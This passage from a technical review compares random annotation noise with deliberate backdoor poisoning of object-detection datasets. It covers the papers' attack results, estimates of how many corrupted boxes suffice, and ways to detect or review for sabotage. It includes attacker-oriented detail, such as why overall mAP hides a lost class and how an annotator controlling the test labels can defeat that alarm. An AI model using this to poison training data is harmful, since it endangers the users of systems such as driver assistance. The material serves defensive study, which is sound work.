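| PASCAL VOC | 61.2 → 55.6 | 74.4 → 67.4 | 70.3 → 64.2 | 80.0 → 73.8 |
| KITTI | 65.3 → 26.7 | 74.7 → 26.7 | 78.5 → 27.3 | 29.2 → 39.4 |
| Cityscapes | 35.9 → 41.0 | 38.1 → 44.4 | 38.2 → 42.5 | 34.2 → 43.8 |

On COCO, the new test labels lower Faster R-CNN's score by 4 points, more than Ryoo and colleagues' detector lost when they flipped 20% of the class names in training. The detectors miss many of the small objects that the new labels add. On Cityscapes, the scores rise, probably because some detections that used to count as false alarms now match a box.

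The KITTI results mostly reflect a change in what counts as an object. The new labels include the "don't care" regions, which the first three detectors had learned to ignore from KITTI's training boxes. Grounding DINO had not learned to ignore them, and it moves from last of the four to first. The paper's conclusion that the ranking of detectors stays largely stable holds on COCO but not on KITTI.

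In an injection experiment, researchers score the clean and the corrupted detector on the same test labels, so much of the distortion from errors in those labels cancels in the comparison. Some of it probably remains, because the detector trained on clean boxes finds more of the objects that the test labels miss and places its boxes more accurately, but its score on flawed test labels reflects neither improvement. The measured loss from corrupted training boxes is then slightly too small.

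Misplaced test boxes also blur the score. Murrugarra-Llerena and Jung, in *Noise-Aware Evaluation of Object Detectors*, calculate by how much. They use the fact that 1 − IoU behaves like a distance, so going from one box to another through a third is never shorter than going directly. It follows that

$$IoU(D,T)\ \text{lies within}\ 1-IoU(A,T)\ \text{of}\ IoU(D,A)$$

where $D$ is the detection, $A$ the annotation and $T$ the true box. If an annotation has an IoU of 0.90 with the true box and a detection has an IoU of 0.72 with the annotation, the detection's true IoU is between 0.62 and 0.82. Whether it deserves to pass a threshold of 0.70 is then unknown.

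To estimate how far COCO's annotations are from the true boxes, Murrugarra-Llerena and Jung treated Ma and colleagues' new boxes as the truth and paired them with the originals. (They also describe Ma and colleagues' corrections as improving detectors on both datasets, which the COCO results contradict.) From the typical error for a box of each size, they recalculated AP with every IoU shifted down and then with every IoU shifted up. For YOLOv10-X, a recent one-stage detector, AP50:95 came out as follows:

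| Objects | Measured | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 37.1 | 21.0 | 51.4 |
| Medium | 59.9 | 50.6 | 67.5 |
| Large | 71.0 | 67.2 | 73.9 |
| All | 54.4 | 44.3 | 63.0 |

Each bound assumes that all annotation errors change the IoU in the same direction. Random errors would raise some values and lower others, so the true AP is probably much closer to the measured one than the bounds suggest. However, Murrugarra-Llerena and Jung discarded 42% of the matched pairs as outliers, so the error estimate leaves out the worst boxes.

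The remaining pairs had a mean IoU of 0.89, which is an error of about 3% of the object's size at each edge by the approximation for small errors given earlier. Wang and colleagues' mildest simulated noise had an average edge error of 4% and lowered the AP50:95 of Faster R-CNN and FCOS by about 4 per cent of its clean value, so training on COCO's typical box errors probably lowers it by less than that. Small objects are the exception, because boxes with both sides under 32 pixels had a mean IoU of only about 0.80, roughly what Liu and colleagues' 10% noise produces.

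## What poisoning experiments report for deliberately corrupted boxes

Someone who corrupts boxes on purpose can choose which errors to introduce, whereas annotators' errors follow unplanned patterns, such as skipping small objects. The attacks below plant a backdoor, a mistake that the detector makes only when a particular visual pattern, the trigger, is in the image. The trigger can be a small printed patch or an arrangement of ordinary objects. The attacker corrupts the boxes that go with the trigger, and the victim then trains on the whole dataset as usual.

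Researchers test a detector trained on deliberately corrupted boxes in two ways. They measure clean mAP on ordinary images to see whether the detector's owner would notice anything wrong. They also measure attack success, which is roughly the share of test objects with the attacker's trigger on which the detector makes the intended mistake, though each paper defines it differently.

### Backdoor versions of the four errors

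In *BadDet*, Chan, Dong and colleagues (2022) tested four attacks on Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3, using PASCAL VOC and COCO. Three of the attacks introduce a familiar annotation error consistently wherever a trigger appears. The generation attack adds a spurious box around the trigger, the regional attack relabels the objects that carry it, and the disappearance attack deletes those objects' boxes. The fourth attack uses a single trigger to relabel every object in the image. The poisoning rate is the share of training images that contain a trigger.

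*AutoDetect* (Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues, 2025) reports that with 30% of the images poisoned, the image-wide attack succeeded on YOLOv3 in 75.7% of cases on VOC and 48.5% on COCO. In all four combinations of detector and dataset, AP50 on clean images was 0.7 to 3.9 points lower after a class-changing attack than after the generation attack. Random class flips also do more harm than random spurious boxes, but the gap between the attacks may partly reflect how many images each one changed.

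Luo, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Untargeted Backdoor Attack Against Object Detection*, tried to make detectors miss any object that carries the trigger, whatever its class. They set the width and height of the marked training objects' boxes to zero rather than deleting the boxes. The table gives AP50:95 on COCO at a poisoning rate of 5%. In the triggered test images, every object carries the trigger.

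| Detector | Clean images, honest boxes | Clean images, 5% corrupted | Triggered images, honest boxes | Triggered images, 5% corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 37.4 | 36.9 | 35.2 | 10.6 |
| Sparse R-CNN | 40.0 | 39.0 | 35.7 | 7.7 |
| TOOD (one-stage) | 41.7 | 41.1 | 39.2 | 13.5 |

The trigger hides part of each object, but this lowers the score of a detector trained without corrupted boxes by only 2 to 4 points, so most of the drop comes from the corrupted boxes. On clean images, the deliberate errors lowered scores about as much as random ones. Randomly deleting 5% of COCO's boxes lowered the score of Ryoo and colleagues' Faster R-CNN by 0.3 points, and the difference between that and the 0.5-point drop here is too small to establish from single runs.

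In *ShrinkBox*, Shahzad, Hanif and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of shrinking boxes deliberately, rather than jittering them at random. Some driver-assistance systems estimate a car's distance from the size of its box, so a box that is too small makes the car seem further away. They shrank the boxes of marked cars in KITTI by the amount that should add 5 metres to the estimated distance, and trained three sizes each of YOLOv9 and YOLOv10. Their poisoning rate is a share of the 14,800 car boxes they considered suitable, out of 35,450 training boxes in all.

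At a poisoning rate of 4%, the attack succeeded 96% of the time on the medium YOLOv9. Larger networks learned the attack from fewer poisoned boxes: at a rate of 1%, it succeeded 31% of the time on the smallest YOLOv10 and 87% on the medium one. On triggered cars, the average distance error rose from 1.67 metres to as much as 5.51 metres. The maximum came at a poisoning rate of 50%, but the average error was at least 5 metres for every detector on which the attack succeeded at least 95% of the time.

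The success figure leaves out some failed attacks. It includes only detections whose IoU with the shrunken box is at least 0.6, and a detection counts as a success if its height is closer to the shrunken height than to the true one. If distance is inversely proportional to box height, a car 10 metres away gets a box with two thirds of its true width and height. If the detector drew the true box despite the trigger, that box would have an IoU of only 0.44 with the shrunken one, so the failed attack would not be counted. This affects cars closer than about 17 metres. The distance errors cover all 1,701 triggered test cars and still show a large effect.

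In *CIS-BA*, Zhao, Lang and colleagues (2025) changed the labels but not the images. Their trigger was a person holding an umbrella overhead, which they found in 1,779 (1.5%) of COCO's 118,287 training images. They either relabeled the person as "stop sign" or deleted the person's box, then fine-tuned pretrained YOLOv3 and YOLOv8 models for 10 and 15 epochs.

| Detector | Clean AP50:95, honest labels | After renaming | After deletion |
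|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 53.70 | 53.23 | 53.48 |
| YOLOv8 | 51.22 | 51.00 | 51.20 |

Zhao and colleagues measured the attacks' success on videos they filmed themselves. Across six videos in which the person held the umbrella steadily, the intended mistake appeared in 98.8 to 99.7% of frames on average, depending on the detector and the attack. Across three videos in which the umbrella moved, the averages ranged from 95.4 to 98.0%. The detectors also made the mistake in 0.5 to 3.9% of frames where the umbrella was outside the defined position.

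### Why detectors learn a consistent error and average out a scattered one

The $(1-r)p$ rule for deleted boxes goes a long way towards explaining these results, once $r$ may differ from one kind of object to another, as it did for near and distant pedestrians:

$$q(x)=(1-r(x))\,p(x)$$

where $r(x)$ is the share of missing boxes among objects that look like $x$.

Suppose a training set contains 10,000 dogs and someone deletes 500 of their boxes at random. Then $r$ is 5% for every dog, and the ideal detector gives an unmistakable dog a score of 0.95. If the 500 missing boxes instead belong to the only dogs with red collars, $r$ is 100% for those dogs and zero for all others, so the ideal detector gives dogs with red collars a score of 0 and the others a score of 1. Both datasets lack 5% of their dog boxes, but only the second trains the detector to miss a particular kind of dog.

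The same applies to class labels. A detector tolerates many label flips when they are spread evenly, but this doesn't help if all 500 dogs with red collars are labeled "cat", because the flip rate among those dogs is 100%. Similarly, a few shrunken boxes scattered among cars have little effect, but if the shrunken boxes all contain a trigger, the detector learns to predict shrunken boxes for cars with the trigger.

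Consistent errors are also easier for real networks to learn. To fit 500 scattered wrong labels, a network must memorize 500 separate objects, and the high loss that Kimhi and colleagues found on randomly renamed objects suggests that it mostly fails to. Learning one visible feature lowers the loss on all 500 consistent errors. Different features can work, since Luo and colleagues tried four trigger patterns and the triggered mAP ended between 8.8 and 10.6 each time.

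Clean mAP stays nearly unchanged because ordinary test images rarely contain the trigger. In the example, the detector performs normally on dogs without red collars. The theoretical limits on malicious errors apply to a rule's average error over all data, which a backdoor barely increases. Random errors at rates of 1 or 2% would also leave clean mAP almost unchanged, so a normal clean score is little help in telling whether a dataset's errors are random or deliberate.

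Searching for the trigger itself can work better. Liezenga and colleagues' AutoDetect looks for patches that do not belong in an image, and in their tests it ranked a patched image above a clean one 94 to 97% of the time. It would not find Zhao and colleagues' umbrellas, because those photographs are unaltered and only their labels are wrong.

### A plateau at 0.9% and failures above 50%

Published results disagree about how much corruption a backdoor needs. Zhao and colleagues report that attack success rises with the poisoning rate and levels off above 0.9% of the images. Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026) re-tested several earlier attacks in *BadDet+*. They conclude that changing the data alone is not enough to make objects disappear, and that BadDet's class-changing attack is effective only on DINO and YOLOv5, at rates above 50%. Their own method made 97 to 98% of triggered objects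 disappear on COCO, but it also changes the training loss, so it requires control of the training run as well as the boxes.

Part of the disagreement comes from the units.

| Experiment | What the rate is a share of | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues' BadDet | training images | every object, or every object of the attacked class, in the image |
| Dunnett and colleagues' re-test of BadDet | training images | one object per image |
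| Luo and colleagues | objects | the object itself |
| Shahzad and colleagues | 14,800 suitable car boxes | the box itself |
| Zhao and colleagues | training images | every person in the defined position, about two per image |

At the same stated rate, the re-test of BadDet can corrupt several times fewer boxes than the original attack, especially on COCO, which has about seven objects per image. Luo and colleagues state that they used a rate of 5%, but Dunnett and colleagues give Luo's rate as 25%. If the re-test used 25%, that could help explain why Faster R-CNN's clean mAP fell from 37.0 to 20.4 in the re-test but only from 37.4 to 36.9 in Luo's original test. The zero-size boxes must also have contributed, because deleting the boxes instead left the re-tested detector at 36.6.

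#### How the papers score success

Luo and colleagues took the fall in mAP on triggered images as evidence that objects had disappeared. But a detector can also lose mAP by drawing two boxes on one object or adding phantom boxes beside it. Dunnett and colleagues observed both errors after training on zero-size boxes, and then counted the objects that the detector no longer found. Faster R-CNN's mAP on triggered images was 3.8, but only 44% of the triggered objects had disappeared. For FCOS, the mAP was 4.9 and 29% had disappeared. The two measures agreed only for DINO, with an mAP of 0.2 and 98% of objects gone.

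The usual measure of a class-change attack has a similar problem. It counts a success when the detector predicts the attacker's class on a triggered object, even if the detector also predicts the true class there. The table gives Dunnett and colleagues' COCO results for attacks that change only the data.

| | FCOS | Faster R-CNN | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP50:95 with honest boxes | 39.2 | 37.0 | 50.4 |
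| **Deleted boxes:** clean AP50:95 | 37.3 | 36.6 | 38.0 |
| Triggered objects that disappear | 35% | 40% | 97% |
| **Renamed boxes:** clean AP50:95 | 36.1 | 35.0 | 46.1 |
| Triggered objects detected as the attacker's class | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Triggered objects also detected as their true class | 76% | 45% | 58% |

By the usual measure, renaming works almost perfectly on all three detectors. But if a car's software reacts to any pedestrian box, an extra "stop sign" box on the same person may change little. Whether 99% is the right success rate depends on how the software handles two conflicting boxes.

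DINO is also an exception in the table to the claim that changing the data is not enough. It learned to ignore triggered objects from deleted boxes alone, although its clean AP50:95 fell by a quarter. The drop was much smaller on MTSD, a dataset of traffic signs, where 94% of the triggered signs went undetected and clean AP50:95 fell only from 59.3 to 56.3. The evidence therefore supports the narrower claim that the effect of corrupting boxes varies greatly from one detector to another.

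Dunnett and colleagues attribute the variation to how detectors match predictions to boxes. FCOS and Faster R-CNN train several predictions on each object, so when training suppresses the true class in one, others may keep it. In DINO and YOLO, they argue, one prediction takes the whole loss. When a box is deleted, they say, the triggered object becomes one of a vast number of background examples, which dilutes its effect. Faster R-CNN should dilute it further, because the sampling in its first stage seldom picks an object without a box. That would fit the traffic-sign results, where only 4% of triggered signs disappeared for Faster R-CNN, compared with 59% for FCOS. On COCO, though, results for the two detectors were about equal, and dilution does not explain why DINO learned to miss signs as readily as to mislabel them.

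#### Where the trigger appears

Most earlier experiments put the trigger in the same place in training and testing. Dunnett and colleagues also placed it at random within the object, which usually lowered the attack success rate. For deleted boxes on traffic signs, the rate fell from 59 to 28% on FCOS and from 65 to 17% on YOLOv5, but only from 94 to 87% on DINO. The finding that BadDet needs a poisoning rate above 50% comes from these harder random-position tests. With a fixed trigger position and BadDet's default poisoning rate, DINO assigned the wrong class to 94% of triggered signs and also detected the true class for only 6%.

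A single trigger for the whole image may depend even more on its position. In *DETOUR*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) trained DETR on VOC images with a patch in the top-left corner and every object renamed "person". In one test, the attack succeeded 87% of the time with the patch in its training position, but only about 4% of the time on average across 144 positions in the image. DETR can relate any part of an image to any other, and it had evidently learned where the patch was as well as what it looked like.

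Zhao and colleagues' trigger avoids this difficulty because it is defined by its position relative to the object. Wherever the person stands, the umbrella is just above them and mostly inside the region the detector classifies.

#### Where the 0.9% comes from

The evidence for the plateau comes from one test video, one detector (YOLOv3) and attacks that change classes. The 3,732 frames that meet the definition all show the same person with the same umbrella, so they are far from independent tests. Dunnett and colleagues scored each triggered object separately across whole test sets. They also changed or removed objects of many classes, whereas Zhao and colleagues' attacks in this test had one or two fixed targets.

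The rule for $r(x)$ suggests another reason why 0.9% may not carry over to other patterns. Zhao and colleagues lowered the rate by poisoning fewer of the images that show a person under an umbrella, but their description does not make clear whether the remaining images stayed in the training set with correct labels. If they did, a rate of 0.9% means that 60% of these images had the wrong label, just past the point where wrong labels outnumber correct ones. The plateau would then mostly reflect how common umbrellas are in COCO. If the remaining images were removed, the plateau reflects how many examples the network needed to learn the pattern, which is closer to the paper's interpretation.

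Much of the apparent contradiction over class changes disappears because Zhao and colleagues used only YOLO detectors, and Dunnett and colleagues also found that renamed boxes easily misled YOLOv5. The results for deleted boxes are harder to reconcile, since poisoning 1.5% of the images was enough on YOLOv3 and YOLOv8, whereas YOLOv5 missed at most 65% of the signs carrying the trigger. Training Faster R-CNN and FCOS on Zhao and colleagues' labels, then testing them on many different people under umbrellas, would show how much of the difference comes from the trigger and how much from the test.

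### When the detector does not find the pattern

Liezenga and colleagues' experiment shows what happens when a deliberate error is not consistent enough for the network to learn. They used 1,456 photographs with 2,438 boxes in three classes: civilian cars, military trucks and tanks. They added a patch to 20, 30 or 40% of the training images, relabeled every object in those images "military truck", and then fine-tuned pretrained YOLO models. The table gives the lowest and highest results across nine patch sizes. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, is measured on clean test images.

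| Detector | Images poisoned | F1 on clean images | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | none | 94.2 | – |
| YOLOv3 | 30% | 77.4–86.0 | 17–29% |
| YOLOv3 | 40% | 62.0–75.1 | 35–52% |
| YOLOv10 | none | 94.9 | – |
| YOLOv10 | 20% | 87.9–92.2 | 5–10% |
| YOLOv10 | 30% | 79.9–86.1 | 17–39% |
| YOLOv10 | 40% | 64.6–76.7 | 37–50% |

In many cases, the detectors misclassified clean images as trucks at least as frequently as patched ones. Much of the measured attack success therefore did not depend on the patch. Liezenga and colleagues suggest that the networks learned to associate other features of cars and tanks with the label "truck" because so many cars and tanks were labeled that way.

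The location of the patch probably contributed. It was in the corner of the image, while the renamed objects could be anywhere. If the network's features for a tank contain little information about the corner, they barely distinguish renamed tanks from the others. The 40% of tanks with the wrong name then act as one-directional label noise, not far below the limit of 50%. The result is ordinary mislabeling with a large loss of clean accuracy, which the owner would probably notice.

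Sabotage can also work without a trigger, where the aim is to make the detector worse on ordinary images. Measuring how much an attacker gains by choosing the boxes would take two detectors trained with the same number of corrupted boxes, one set chosen and the other random, and tested on the same clean images. Luo, Shahzad, Zhao and Dunnett and their colleagues report no such comparison, and their attacks aim to leave clean accuracy intact. Liezenga and colleagues come closest, though unintentionally, but they have no run in which the same number of boxes had random wrong names, so their results cannot show how much worse a consistent wrong name is. Chadwick and Newman's one-directional label flips on KITTI reduced accuracy far more than Ryoo and colleagues' evenly spread flips on COCO, as theory predicts, but the two set-ups differ too much to show how much of the difference comes from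 the pattern of flips.

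## How many boxes an attacker needs compared with random error

Even without a direct comparison of chosen and random errors, the random-error results put an upper limit on how many boxes an attacker needs. This limit is easier to compare with attacks when given as a number of boxes rather than a percentage. COCO's 2017 training set has about 860,000 boxes, including some that cover a whole crowd. The box counts below are calculated from published scores and dataset sizes, not measured.

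### Random error counted in boxes

When Ryoo and colleagues gave 20% of COCO's boxes a random wrong class label, Faster R-CNN lost 2.4 points of AP50:95. If the loss is proportional to the share of boxes changed, a one-point loss would take mislabeling 8.3% of the boxes, or about 72,000. Deleting 20% of the boxes lowered AP50:95 by 1.3 points, so a one-point loss would take deleting about 15%, or 132,000. Calculating from their results at 5% noise gives different counts, and interpolating between the two measured noise rates on either side of a one-point loss gives a third estimate.

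| Boxes for a one-point loss | From the 20% result | From the 5% result | Interpolated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class flips | 72,000 | 48,000 | 52,000 |
| Jitter | 86,000 | 108,000 | 96,000 |
| Missing boxes | 132,000 | 143,000 | 129,000 |
| Spurious boxes | 191,000 | 143,000 | more than 172,000 |

The choice of slope changes the count for flips by a third, because the first 5% of flips did more damage per box than later ones. The 5% results are also the least precise. Ryoo and colleagues round scores to a tenth of a point, so a reported loss of 0.3 could be anything from 0.2 to 0.4, which puts the count for missing boxes between 108,000 and 215,000. Even the interpolated counts rest on one training run per setting.

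Halving Faster R-CNN's score takes about 950,000 errors, more than one for every box in the dataset. This estimate comes from interpolating between the mixtures with 20% and 30% of each error type.

The number of boxes needed to do a given amount of damage depends on how accuracy is measured. If accuracy at a fixed score threshold fell in proportion to the deleted boxes on COCO, roughly as it did for Andvaag and colleagues' seedlings, deleting 15% of the boxes would lower that accuracy by about 15%, but would lower AP by only 3% of its clean value.

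### Why the random count is a ceiling

An attacker who can edit every box can also pick boxes at random. Training depends only on the finished dataset and not on the reasons for its errors, so a random selection does the same harm whoever makes it. The attacker can therefore do at least as much damage as chance does with the same number of boxes. More formally, let $S$ be a set of $n$ corrupted boxes and $L(S)$ the loss it causes. The most harmful set cannot be milder than the average one:

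$$\max_{|S|=n} L(S)\ \ge\ \operatorname*{average}_{|S|=n} L(S)$$

If 52,000 random flips lower a detector's score by one point, an attacker needs at most 52,000 to do the same. This sets no minimum, so the true number could be 50,000 or 500. The malicious-noise theorem does not give a minimum for COCO either, because it describes the worst possible distribution of data.

The ceiling applies only to the dataset, detector and kind of error in the random experiment, and only if the attacker can alter enough of the dataset. Random flips on 52,000 boxes would affect about a third of COCO's images. A contractor who annotates 5% of the images controls about 43,000 boxes, too few to reproduce that experiment.

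For deletion, the ceiling on how many boxes an attacker needs is probably far above the true minimum. Suppose three classes have 2,000 boxes each, about the size of several COCO classes, and an average AP of 37.4. If an attacker deletes all 6,000 boxes and the detector never learns the three classes, mAP falls by 3 × 37.4 / 80, or 1.4 points. Deleting 6,000 boxes at random would lower mAP by about 0.05 points at the 20% slope. Nobody has run this experiment, but the estimate assumes only that a detector can't learn a class without examples, which is safe unless the network already knew the class.

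### Losing one class

The same reasoning applies to an attacker who wants the detector to miss a single class. Random deletion must remove $rN$ of the dataset's $N$ boxes to delete a share $r$ of that class's boxes. An attacker who targets the class deletes only $r\,n_c$, where $n_c$ is the number of boxes in the class. The attacker therefore needs to delete fewer boxes by a factor of $N/n_c$, whatever $r$ is.

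The number of random deletions needed to match one chosen deletion varies widely between classes. *The Open Images Dataset V4* (2018) reports 257,253 boxes for COCO's most common class, "person", and 198 for its rarest, "hair drier". An attacker's chosen deletion is therefore worth about 3 random ones for people and about 4,300 for hair driers. Under the $(1-r)p$ rule, pushing an ideal detector's scores for hair driers below 0.5 takes 100 chosen deletions or about 430,000 random ones.

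Random label flips narrow the gap between random error and an attack because they also add false boxes to rare classes. If 1.8% of COCO's boxes, about 15,000, get a random wrong label, the dataset will contain roughly as many false hair driers as real ones. This may or may not lower the class's AP much, since the two detectors in Zhu and colleagues' tests differed widely on the rare class, swimming pools.

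#### Why overall mAP is a poor alarm

Losing a class completely lowers mAP by that class's AP divided by the number of classes. If a rare COCO class has an AP of 20, the loss is 20/80, or 0.25 points, which would lower Faster R-CNN from 37.4 to about 37.15. The model's owner could easily mistake that drop for variation between random seeds. Losing the hair drier class would lower mAP even less, since detectors often score below 10 AP on it.

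Losing a common class also lowers mAP only a little, because each class counts equally in the mean. The person class has 30% of the boxes but makes up only one eightieth of the mean. Ma and colleagues' Faster R-CNN had an AP of 51.6 for people. If a detector with that AP stopped detecting people and kept its AP on every other class, its mAP would fall by 0.65 points, less than the 0.9-point drop from 5% random flips.

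The more classes a dataset has, the less useful mAP is for detecting an attack on one of them. When a class's AP drops from 20 to 0, mAP falls by 6.7 points on KITTI's three classes, 1 point on PASCAL VOC's 20 and 0.03 points on the 600 classes of Open Images. *The Open Images Dataset V4* reports that 517 of the dataset's classes have more boxes than COCO's rarest class, which has 198, so about 80 have 198 or fewer.

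AP and recall for each class give better warning, because they drop to zero when a class is lost. They are less useful for a partial loss in a rare class. If hair driers are as common in COCO's 5,000 validation images as in the training set, there are about eight of them, and each one changes recall by about 12 points. A drop from five found to three could be chance, while a drop from 60 to 35 among 100 test objects would be far larger than chance would explain.

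Objects missing from the test labels can also make this warning less reliable. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* finds that corrected labels for COCO's validation images contain 51.5% more people, 73.1% more sheep and 123.6% more birds than the originals. The original labels therefore leave out more than half the birds, partly because of crowd boxes. If a detector stopped finding the kinds of birds that have no box, recall on the original labels would not change.

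An attacker who annotates both the training and test images can defeat the alarm. COCO's evaluation code excludes any class without test boxes from the mean. If the class with an AP of 20 had no boxes in either set, mAP would rise from 37.4 to 37.6. Someone outside the annotation team therefore needs to label at least part of the test set.

### Triggered behaviour counted in boxes

Random error has no equivalent of a backdoor, because it does not target objects that carry a trigger. Published backdoor attacks corrupt few boxes. Zhao and colleagues found 3,645 pairs of a person and an umbrella in the 1,779 COCO images that matched their trigger. Renaming or deleting the people changed at most 3,645 boxes, or 0.4% of all boxes and 1.4% of person boxes. Even AP for people would barely change, since recall would fall by at most about 1.4 points if the trigger were equally common in the test images.

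Some published backdoor attacks fail at low rates, but those results conflict less with the count above when the rates are converted to numbers of boxes. Dunnett and colleagues reported a 50% threshold for renamed boxes on a small set of traffic-sign images. In a later test they used 50 and 100 clean images, which they describe as about 2% and 4% of the training data, so the whole set had about 2,500 images. If each corrupted image has one corrupted sign, a 50% rate is about 1,250 boxes. The plateau that Zhao and colleagues reported at 0.9% of COCO's images is about 2,200 boxes.

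| Experiment | Stated rate | Corrupted boxes, approximately | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, people under umbrellas in COCO | 0.9% of images | 2,200 | success stops rising with more boxes |
| Dunnett and colleagues, renamed traffic signs | 50% of images | 1,250 | works above this rate on DINO and YOLOv5 only |
| Shahzad and colleagues, shrunken cars in KITTI | 4% of suitable cars | 590 | 96% success on the medium YOLOv9 |
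| Liezenga and colleagues, renamed vehicles | 40% of images | at most 1,000 | 35–52% success and a large loss on clean images |

The rates stated by Zhao and colleagues and by Dunnett and colleagues differ by a factor of 55, but their box counts differ by a factor of less than two. This suggests that a detector needs a certain number of examples to learn a trigger, and that their share of the dataset matters less. The evidence is thin, because the two experiments also differ in detector, trigger, training length and definition of success. Planting the same number of triggered boxes in a small and a large version of one dataset would test this explanation.

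Corrupting many boxes does not guarantee a successful attack either. Liezenga and colleagues changed up to 1,000 of 2,438 boxes without producing a reliable trigger. Some goals may be unreachable however many boxes an attacker corrupts. Dunnett and colleagues found that deleting more triggered boxes made FCOS and Faster R-CNN miss more triggered objects, but also severely reduced clean mAP. When the attack changed class labels instead, both detectors still found some of the targeted objects under their true class, even with a corrupted box in every eligible image.

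### What could raise the count

#### Rare classes are easy to inspect

One person could check all 198 hair-drier boxes in about half an hour at ten seconds each. Comparing each class's box count with an earlier release or a rough expectation would be even faster and would reveal a class that had disappeared. The small count therefore helps the attacker only if nobody looks at classes separately. Inspection is harder when the target is a small group inside a large class, such as people under umbrellas, because the total for "person" barely changes.

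#### Pretrained weights may preserve a class

Most teams start from a network that already recognizes many objects, so deleting a class's boxes may not remove the detector's ability to find that class. Michielsen's results for the pretrained YOLOv8 are consistent with this. But Zhao and colleagues' detectors were also pretrained, and YOLOv3 still learned the umbrella trigger in 10 epochs.

That result does not settle the question for rare classes. Ten passes over up to 3,645 corrupted people give the network up to about 36,000 wrong examples, while ten passes over 198 unboxed hair driers give it fewer than 2,000. Many detectors also put little weight on each of those 2,000 because they count as background. A pretrained detector might therefore keep finding hair driers for some time. Fine-tuning a COCO detector on COCO without one class's boxes would measure this directly, but none of the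 poisoning studies did so.

The damage can also persist when a corrupted detector is trained further on clean images. Dunnett and colleagues continued training their corrupted traffic-sign detectors on 50 or 100 clean images, repeating each setting ten times. Renamed boxes still posed a significant threat to every detector except FCOS, for which one of the two methods of continued training worked. Training on thousands of clean images might work better.

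#### Label review limits the attacker

Review works well against an attacker who imitates random error. If 52,000 boxes are mislabeled, a reviewer who checks 50 boxes at random has about a 95% chance of seeing at least one of them. For the same chance, the reviewer would need to check about 1,200 boxes if 2,200 are mislabeled, and about 13,000 if 198 are.

A reviewer who finds a wrong name may also not recognize it as sabotage. If COCO's training labels have 0.7 wrong names per 100 boxes, as its validation labels do, the reviewer's 13,000 boxes would contain about 90 accidental errors alongside the few deliberate ones. Deleted boxes are even harder to detect, because they cannot appear in a sample of boxes. The reviewer has to search whole images for them, and people without boxes are common in COCO even without an attack.

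Reviewers do better if they group the errors they find. Three boxes labeled "stop sign" that each contain a person under an umbrella are strong evidence of a pattern, unlike three unrelated mistakes. An independent team could also relabel a sample of images and compare the two sets of labels by class and by what stands near each object. Zhao and colleagues assume an attacker, such as an annotation contractor, who controls the labels but not the images or the training. That attacker would not control the independent team's labels.

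Checking the finished detector is a weaker substitute. Zhao and colleagues tested Detector Cleanse, a program that looks for suspicious predictions while the detector runs, on 30 triggered images per attack. It flagged 5 images (16.7%) when the attack had changed the labels on people and 1 image (3.3%) when the attack had deleted the boxes.

### The counts by goal

The table uses COCO's size for the random counts. The rates for deliberate errors keep the units of the original experiments.

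| Goal | Random-error count | Published deliberate rate | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower AP50:95 by one point | 50,000–70,000 flips or about 130,000 deletions | none for a chosen set of boxes with no trigger | Fair for the random counts, which come from single runs of one detector. They cap the attacker's count and set no minimum. |
| Lose one class | about 430,000 deletions to push its ideal scores below 0.5; flips may harm rare classes much sooner | none; the rarest class has 198 boxes, 0.02% of the total | Strong for the effect on mAP, which follows from its definition. Untested for how completely a pretrained detector forgets the class. |
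| Rename objects that carry a trigger | no equivalent | 0.9% of images (about 2,200 boxes) on YOLOv3; above 50% of images (about 1,250 boxes) on DINO and YOLOv5 | Good for YOLO detectors and DINO. On FCOS and Faster R-CNN the true class often remains as a second detection. |
| Make objects that carry a trigger disappear | no equivalent | 1.5% of images (at most 3,645 boxes) on YOLOv3 and YOLOv8 | Mixed. DINO learns it from deleted boxes, FCOS and Faster R-CNN mostly do not, and results for YOLO detectors conflict. |
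| Shrink the boxes of objects that carry a trigger | no equivalent | 4% of suitable car boxes (about 590) on YOLOv9 | Limited to one study of one class, with a success measure that omits some failures. |
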